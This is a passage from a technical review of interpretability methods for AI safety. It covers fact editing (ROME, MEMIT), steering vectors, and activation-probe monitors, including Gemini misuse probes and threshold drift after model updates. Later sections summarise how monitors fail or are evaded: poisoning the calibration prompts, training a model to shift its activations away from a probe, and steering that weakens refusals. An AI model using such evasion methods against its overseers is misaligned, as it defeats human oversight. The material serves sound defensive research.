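Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when they process the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

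### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of an MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k$ is the pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces. The MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, turns it into the value $Wk$, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" by averaging the neuron activations over texts with different beginnings.
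2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, with little change to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, disturbing other memories as little as possible:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other subject, with key $k$, the MLP's output changes by

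$$(\hat W - W)k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

If the fraction is 0, the edit does not affect that subject. If it is 0.3, the subject receives 30 percent of the change that made the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Side effects therefore depend on how similar the keys are, whether or not the subjects are related.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the true one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Edits generalized best in the middle layers, where the average tracing effects were also strong, and the researchers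 took this as confirmation that they had located the facts.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands at once and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first works out what the residual stream at layer 8 should contain for each new fact. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. The update to each layer's matrix is

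$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\mathsf T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\mathsf T})^{-1},$$

where $K_1$ contains the keys of all the new facts, $R$ contains the differences between the desired and current values, and $C_0$ represents the old memories. A larger $C_0$ protects the old memories more strongly. Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not force every new fact to fit exactly, but minimizes the total error over old and new facts.

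After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the original in 98.9 percent of cases, and in 88.6 percent when the prompts were reworded. Similar subjects kept their answers in 73.7 percent of cases, down from 83.5 percent before editing. ROME, which applies edits one at a time, began to degrade at 32 edits and scored about 50 percent on all three measures after 10,000.

### Tracing does not predict where editing works

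Tracing and editing can agree on average without agreeing for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

They edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the rewrite score is

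$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p},$$

so that 1 is complete success. They compared this score with the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs around the same layer. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there.

They were not. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

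| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

One reason for caution is that tracing had little variation to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so the choice of layer may matter mainly because edits work less well at the last layer. But tracing was not much more useful on reworded prompts, where ROME's success varied more. The layer explained only 27.9 percent of that variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 percent.

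The main result held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. It also held for 74 facts that tracing located in a few layers. When Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead, the results still did not predict where editing would work. So neither a sufficiency test nor a necessity test was a useful guide to the best layer to edit.

The researchers then tried editing tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already got right. Tracing helped most to predict rewrite scores when they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is almost the same set-up as tracing. Even then, it explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation in scores, and for erasing facts it added at most 0.3 percent.

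Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result for each fact to choose the layer. For choosing a layer, this comes close to the pessimistic interpretation that locating a behaviour is useless for editing it. They prefer the explanation that tracing measures which activations carry information about the fact, while editing requires a place where a change can override that information. Since all the layers add to the same residual stream, a strong enough change in one can outweigh what several others contribute.

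The second interpretation fits the evidence better. Tracing did help identify the MLPs and the last token of the subject's name as good targets. Guo and colleagues' edits to the lookup layers showed that location can also affect how far an edit carries over. Hase and colleagues studied only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

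### Beyond the edited prompt

Sufficiency on the edited prompt is a modest achievement. Let $f$ be the original model, $g$ the edited one, and $S$ the set of all prompts whose answers ought to change. Then

$$\text{generalization: } g(x) \text{ is the new correct answer for every } x \in S,$$
$$\text{specificity: } g(x) = f(x) \text{ for every } x \notin S.$$

A successful edit shows that $g$ is right on one member of $S$. Everything else needs separate tests.

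The measured success rate of model editing depends heavily on the test. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) used six editing methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96 percent, but the average was 38.5 percent when Llama 2 7B Chat had to write out its own answers.

Two features of the earlier tests explain most of the gap. The tests fed the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake could not lead to others. They also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever came next. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about when April Fools' Day ends at noon, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In Llama 3 8B, ROME's success rate was 78.3 percent with replies cut off and 55.6 percent with full replies. With reworded questions, the average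 success rate over three models and all the methods was 35.1 percent, compared with 77.9 percent under the older tests.

A model can also learn to produce the new answer regardless of the question's meaning. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edits with affirmative and negated versions of the same statement. Every method did very well when the test matched the edit, but had very low success when the evaluation also included the opposite version, which suggests that the edits had created a shortcut to certain words.

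Facts that follow from the edit are harder still to get right. For example, if the Space Needle is in Paris, its visitors need euros. Even a simple reversal can fail. Meng and colleagues found that ROME needs separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 questions that require reasoning from edited facts. On these questions, a method called MeLLo was 39.47 percent accurate with GPT-4o mini but only 3.83 percent accurate with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. MeLLo keeps the new facts outside the model's weights, so the difficulty lies partly in reasoning from the facts, not just in storing them.

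*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a method that improved on the best earlier one by 6.3 percent for questions that combine two facts and by 15.8 percent for those that combine four. The test used a lenient standard, counting an edit as successful if the new answer was more likely than the old one. The researchers also specified for every method which other facts in the chain had to change. A developer correcting a real model would have to work that out first.

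Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on seemingly unrelated facts whose internal representations happen to be close. The second kind is expected from ROME's formula, because changing the output for one key also partly changes it for similar keys. Estimates of the damage vary widely. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects after a single edit, but in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), all but two methods scored below 40 percent for preserving unrelated answers in Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), Pohl, Ploner and Akbik found that changing the metric or the number of edits per batch can change which method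 ranks best.

Repeated edits make the damage much clearer. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a steady decline in the accuracy of neighbouring facts as researchers edited GPT-J one fact at a time. The model also forgot earlier edits, though MEMIT lost almost three times fewer than ROME. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row and had the models write out their answers:

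| Method | New answers correct | Unrelated answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1% | 0–2.8% |
| MEMIT | 0–0.2% | 0% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 22.9–53.1% | 0.4–20.4% |
| GRACE, which stores edits in an added module | 1.5–2.2% | 100% |

The ranges cover three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GRACE preserved everything else but hardly changed the answers it was supposed to change. Making many edits in one batch helped MEMIT, but no method tested in batches reached 30 percent after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. MEMIT's much better result on 10,000 facts came from a single batch, scored by comparing the probabilities of two answers.

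These six methods all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer work has begun to use harder tests. *EtCon* (2025) asks models to reason step by step and has another model judge the whole reply. *FisherEdit* (2026) applies edits in batches of 100 without resetting the model, tests every edit at the end, and checks whether the model can still program and follow instructions.

### Steering as a temporary edit

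Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can switch it off. Otherwise it raises the same questions as an edit. A successful steering vector shows that adding a particular direction, at a particular place and strength, is sufficient to shift the behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that successful steering can be misleading evidence of where a model represents a concept. They repeated an experiment that steered Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, towards more truthful answers. They used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Steering at those heads worked much better than steering at 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the model represents truth there.

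The comparison depended on using steering vectors calculated from the average difference between activations on true and false answers. Wang and Veitch trained the best possible intervention for each set of heads instead. With these interventions, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, which did about as well as training across all the heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

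This helps someone who only wants more truthful answers, because they can edit the model in many places. It also supports the part of the hypothesis that distinguishes where to edit from where the model computed the old behaviour. But if an edit almost anywhere succeeds, success at one place is very weak evidence about how the model works. The refusal direction has better support, because ablating it also reduced refusals.

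Steering also generalizes unevenly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Tan and colleagues (2024) on Llama 2 7B Chat and a Qwen model. A vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, and on a substantial share of them it pushed the behaviour in the wrong direction. This was partly because the models preferred certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

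The vectors had less effect when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They transferred best to situations where the model already behaved as desired without steering, which is where operators need them least. It is therefore risky to assume that a vector that worked in one setting will work in a similar one.

Steering also has side effects. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), vectors for other behaviours changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, partly because the vectors interfered with refusal. The effect grew with model size. Removing the part of the vectors that overlapped with refusal restored only some of the original safety. Steered models also refused more harmless requests.

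### Dormant pathways

A patch or a steering vector may even work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction instead of a whole activation. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction $v$ of length one gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^{\mathsf T}h_A - v^{\mathsf T}h_B)\,v.$$

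Suppose $v$ combines two directions at right angles:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The prompts' activations differ along the disconnected direction, but this has no effect on later layers. Both prompts have the same activation along the dormant direction, though changing it would change the output. If the prompts differ by 8 along the disconnected direction, the patch adds 4 along each direction. The 4 along the dormant direction changes the answer, although the model never used that direction to distinguish the prompts. Patching the whole activation would have no effect, because it would leave the dormant direction unchanged.

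MLP layers have many disconnected directions because they usually have several times more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the desired way. On the indirect-object task, they applied DAS to an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. Patching along the trained direction still changed the answer as if the direction carried the positions of the names.

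They also showed that such a patch is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. ROME can therefore insert a fact by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that never stored the original fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at so many layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to accept. In their view, the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice result from how that team trained and evaluated the directions. Both sides can accept that a successful patch changes the output, but they disagree about what it reveals.

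Later evidence partly supports each side. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines why patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, patching along $(v_{\text{disconnected}} - v_{\text{dormant}})/\sqrt2$ would add −4 along the dormant direction and cancel the first patch.

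In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the entire last activation before the output had the same effect on a movie-review task as changing the entire prompt. Patching one direction learned by DAS moved the answer three times as far. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead of rewarding ever larger effects. This held across 14 models, which supports the view that the excess is largely due to how the direction is trained. But learned directions also had effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect, the situation Makelov and colleagues warned about. Patching the whole activation at the same place is therefore a useful check on claims about a learned direction.

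### What a safe edit requires

A dormant pathway does not matter to a developer if the edited model behaves well on every relevant prompt. The difficulty is that the developer has to find out whether it does. If the edit corrects the maximum daily dose of a drug, the tests fall into three groups:

| Demand | What to test |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The original question now gets the new dose, even in a model with hundreds of earlier edits |
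| Generalization | Reworded questions and complete replies give the new dose; calculations such as the number of tablets a day use it |
| Specificity | Doses of other drugs, earlier corrections, general abilities and refusals of harmful requests stay the same |

The hypothesis is therefore only partly right. The developer does not need to find where the model computed the old dose, but evidence of sufficiency covers only the demand in the first row, which is not enough to show that an edit is safe. The other two demands can also conflict. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on CounterFact, the new answer became more probable than the old one on 96.6 percent of reworded prompts, but only 10.3 percent of similar subjects kept the right answer. Limiting the size of the weight changes lowered the first figure to 47.9 percent and raised the second to 78.6 percent.

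## Monitoring a model while it runs

A monitor reads the prompt, the reply or the activations without changing the model, and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. The score can be useful even if it only accompanies the harmful behaviour, as a falling barometer warns of a storm without causing it. It therefore doesn't have to come from a component that is sufficient to produce the behaviour, although the hypothesis would require this.

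### Prediction without causation

The causal notions of sufficiency and necessity have predictive counterparts. A signal is predictively sufficient if harm is likely whenever it fires, and predictively necessary if harm rarely occurs without it. Precision measures the first and recall the second:

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alarm}), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{harm}).$$

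Both belong on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, association.

A probe can have perfect precision and recall without reading anything that causes the harm. Suppose component A produces a harmful reply whenever it is on, and nothing else produces one. Component C copies A's value, but no later layer uses C. A probe on C has a precision and recall of 1. But ablating C doesn't prevent the harmful replies, and switching C on in a harmless run doesn't produce one.

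Causal evidence does not guarantee a good alarm. In the toy model's OR case, A is sufficient for the harm, so an alarm on A has no false positives, but it misses every case in which B alone causes the harm. In the AND case, A is necessary for the harm, so an alarm on A catches every case of harm, but it also goes off whenever A is on and B is off. For example, if A were the ability to write code, the alarm would go off for every programmer who used the model.

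Nor does a successful probe show that the activations hold a secret. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model computes its activations from the text it has read. If $Y$ is the harm, $A$ the activations and $O$ everything the model has read, then

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0,$$

which means that the activations add no information for an ideal monitor that already has the text. Real monitors are not ideal, and a probe may find cheaply what a text classifier would need far more data or computation to work out. But when a probe does better than a text classifier, this is not evidence that it has found a cause or a hidden intention.

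### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a model handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate,

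$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Perfect recall would raise precision to only about 9 percent. To make half the alarms right, the operator would have to lower the false positive rate to about 0.009 percent, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless exchanges. The original monitor would look excellent on a test set in which half the exchanges were harmful, because 99.9 percent of its alarms would be right.

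Whether a precision of 8 percent is good enough depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Reviewers who read the 1,090 flagged exchanges instead of all million would still find 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the operator automatically suspended an account after each alarm, it would suspend about 11 innocent users for every guilty one.

A high AUROC does not show that a monitor is useful, because AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would use. For example, a monitor could score 1 percent of harmless exchanges above every harmful one and the other 99 percent below every harmful one. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent it would catch no harmful exchanges. To catch any, it would have to flag 1 percent of harmless exchanges, or 10,000 in every million.

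### Probes for misuse of Gemini

Google DeepMind has used activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which covered prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones, since a security engineer may ask how a famous breach happened or want a program checked for weaknesses. A second language model can tell them apart, but if it is as capable as the first, it can double the cost of every exchange. A probe is cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

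The simplest probe they tested scores each token and takes the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\mathsf T}x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens and $w$ is the learned direction. Trained on short prompts, it missed 14 percent of short attacks. When the researchers hid attacks in very long prompts full of ordinary code, up to about a million tokens, it missed 99 percent. Averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens score 5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is almost exactly −1.

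Taking the highest score instead of the average causes false alarms on long harmless prompts, because any one of their hundreds of thousands of tokens can score high by accident. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and then uses the highest of these averages.

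| Errors | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
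| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless questions about security flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The researchers combined false alarms and missed attacks into one error score, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily because attacks are rare. The weighted error was 6.2 percent for the averaging probe, 2.6 percent for the selected probe and 2.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

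Other ways to deal with long prompts were to train on them or to change the probe's design. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88 percent of long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.3 percent when its training included long ones. But including long prompts meant training took 22 times the resources. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs found one that had a weighted error of 2.5 percent when trained without long prompts.

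Combining the two kinds of monitor was the cheapest improvement. In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases alone and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. Passing about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade could also outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

If the rates for short prompts held in the example of a million exchanges, the selected probe would raise about 91 true alarms and 7,000 false ones, which is why a probe needs this kind of help. Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own would not solve the problem either, because it would raise about 3,000 false alarms. An operator could reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter threshold than the researchers did, but would then miss more attacks.

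The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in products that use Gemini. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also studied only prompts, so their results do not show how well a probe would detect harm that first appears in the model's reply.

### What a claim about an alarm has to specify

Gao's audit deals with the step from a probe that ranks cases well to an alarm that someone can rely on. Each claim about an alarm has to fix eight things:

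- the event that the alarm predicts;
- the information available to a rival monitor at the same moment;
- which cases count as the same, so that near-copies do not appear in both training and test data;
- when the monitor reads the score;
- the unit that an alarm interrupts, such as a request or a whole task;
- the rival monitor used for comparison;
- how the operator sets the threshold;
- the costs of monitoring and of intervening.

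Gao then grades the evidence on three levels. At the first level, a probe can rank new cases by their activations. At the second, it also improves on a strong monitor that sees the same text. At the third, an alarm with a threshold fixed in advance stays within its limit on false alarms and detects enough of the harm.

None of the four settings in the audit reached the third level. The two most successful were recognizing high-stakes requests and predicting refusals, where monitors that combined activations with text reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At thresholds set to allow at most 5 percent false alarms, they detected 64 percent of high-stakes requests and 72 percent of refusals. A text monitor alone detected only 38 percent of high-stakes requests, so the activations helped.

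The worst result came from AgentDojo, a test of whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at the threshold for 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the malicious instructions. Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks, but two more would hardly have changed the result. Other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms, produced 19 to 20 percent on the test data.

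The unit matters because an agent may give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If each chance carries a risk $p$ and the $n$ chances are independent, the risk for the whole task is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a monitor had a 5 percent risk of a false alarm at each of ten steps, 40 percent of harmless tasks would set off at least one alarm. A false positive rate measured on single steps can therefore greatly understate how many harmless tasks someone has to stop and review.

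Setting a strict threshold also requires a lot of harmless data. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless tasks, the chance that the actual false positive rate is still above $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 5 percent, the operator needs 59 tasks. The 0.1 percent rate in the earlier example would require 2,995. Gao had only 23 in the fourth setting, which used an agent that operates business software through a browser, and set no threshold there. Harmless data are usually plentiful, but the calculation assumes that they resemble the traffic the monitor will run on, and the AgentDojo thresholds show that this assumption can fail badly.

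### Learning from a handful of harmful examples

Harmful data can also be scarce. If a model misbehaves only once in ten thousand exchanges, a developer may have just a few confirmed cases to train a probe on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes trained on few positive examples detect spam and dishonest answers.

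With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negative examples worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. On spam, using 1,750 negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 and their recall at a 1 percent false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points. On dishonest answers, AUROC rose by 0.055 and recall by 3.4 points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit was much smaller.

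Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write extra spam messages based on the few real ones. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real messages. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style. Probes tended to need fewer examples in larger models, which is encouraging for monitoring future systems.

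These results concern training, and a developer also has to test whether the probe works. If a probe catches all of ten independent harmful cases, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its recall is at least 74 percent. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negative examples lowered recall slightly, so a probe trained on very few cases may not work well on a new form of the same harm.

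### SAE features or raw activations

An SAE probe is a classifier trained on SAE features instead of raw activations. The researcher runs the activations through an SAE and trains the classifier on the features whose average values differ most between harmful and harmless examples. Each feature is supposed to represent one meaningful concept, so the probe might be less likely to learn accidental patterns and more likely to work on new kinds of input.

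The largest comparison found no such advantage. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of probe on 113 datasets. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improved results when the method was chosen using validation data alone. Adding SAE probes made results slightly worse with plenty of balanced data, and made no meaningful difference when examples were few or one class was rare. When some labels were wrong, the researchers compared the two kinds of probe directly and again found no advantage for SAE probes. On eight datasets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for instance because they were in another language, SAE probes often did worse.

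Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to real monitoring. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests and tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes on about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

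Two studies from companies had results more favorable to SAE probes. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used activations from GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes that used each feature's highest value in the text did better than probes on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main comparison, which may account for part of the difference.

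In the OpenAI study, Tillman and Mossing got the best results by adding a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and training a probe on the activations that followed, rather than on SAE features or the original activations. This needed less training data and generalized well, but the model has to process the text a second time. They recommend SAE probes only when there is no computation to spare for this second pass.

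Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE probes that find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to a shopping company's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained the SAE probes and other probes on invented messages. The SAE probes worked better on real messages, and were 10 to 500 times cheaper than language models with comparable accuracy. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, suggests that its result may differ from earlier ones because the change from invented to real data was large, the probes judged single tokens instead of whole prompts, and many messages were in Japanese. On English-only data, the SAE probes had no advantage. A small language model trained specifically for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another.

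SAEs may also help when nobody has examples of the harm. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports on detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. Switching one of them from raw activations to SAE features raised its average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.81. Better SAEs could also narrow the gap with raw activations when labelled data is available. But in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), probes on raw activations still did best on unfamiliar inputs, even after a training change made the SAE features more robust.

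An operator with labelled examples should therefore start with a plain probe and adopt SAE features only if they do better on realistic tests. SAEs help more consistently by letting people read the features and notice when a probe depends on something irrelevant. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected the data before comparing the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without SAEs, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same team, describes the search as considerably easier with existing SAE tools.

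### After a model update

Developers update their models often, and an operator may keep the old probe and threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set the thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to updated versions of the models. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates, with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

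The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, where most of the updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions. In the other nine tests, where most of the updates were to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

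The largest increase was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, in a Mistral model. The AUROC fell by less than 0.006 in that test and changed by no more than that in any other. A different Mistral update halved detection, from 74 to 37 percent of harmful prompts, but lowered the AUROC only from 0.978 to 0.973.

These figures are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags about 9 percent of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the change in the false positive rate. A model based on those two numbers matched that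 change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 percent of 63 measurements.

The operator can correct this by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold so that the probe again flags 1 percent of them. This needs no new labels, and in the first nine tests it brought the average false positive rate to within 2 percent of its target. However, it does not always restore detection. After the largest increase, the probe caught 35 percent of harmful prompts with the reset threshold, compared with 40 percent before the update.

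An attacker can also tamper with the stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a rate of 1 percent, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so adding ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. Shire and Kim found that the probe then caught at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts.

Some model updates make a probe worse at ranking prompts. Shire and Kim cite Duan (2026), who found that further training often lowered an old probe's AUROC enough to make it stale. Resetting the threshold cannot fix this, because the probe's scores no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as they did.

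### Whether a correlated signal will last

These failures support an objection to monitors that rely only on correlation. Finding a correlation in one dataset does not, by itself, give a reason to expect it elsewhere. For example, a probe could have scored well on the DeepMind team's data by detecting the brackets, which any attacker could have left out. But if a model could not produce the harm without a certain internal state, a monitor that detected that state would keep working however the attacker phrased the request.

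The objection is strongest when someone is trying to evade the monitor. An attacker who controls a model's training can target the probe directly. Shire and Kim cite an experiment in which further training taught a model to alter its activations along the monitored direction. Detection fell, and new probes trained on the model's ordinary activations could still be evaded. In their own experiments, an attacker who controlled an update lowered detection of one of three kinds of harm in three out of five attempts. Neither the AUROC nor the estimated false positive rate showed any sign of the drop.

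The reply is that operators can test a monitor and recalibrate it without knowing why it works. For example, they can reset its threshold on stored prompts without assuming anything about whether the probe reads a cause. They can also test how well the monitor detects attacks. Shire and Kim kept a secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each of the three categories, and a check on these exposed every hidden attack. However, they devised the check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker had tried to evade it.

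Such tests would still be necessary even with causal knowledge. An update can change a mechanism as easily as a correlation, and if it shifts every score, even a threshold on a cause will be wrong. On long prompts, averaging hid signs of an attack that were still present in the activations, where probes that used the highest score could still detect them. This failure had little to do with causation, and an ablation experiment on short prompts would not have revealed it. Kramár and colleagues discovered it by testing on long prompts.

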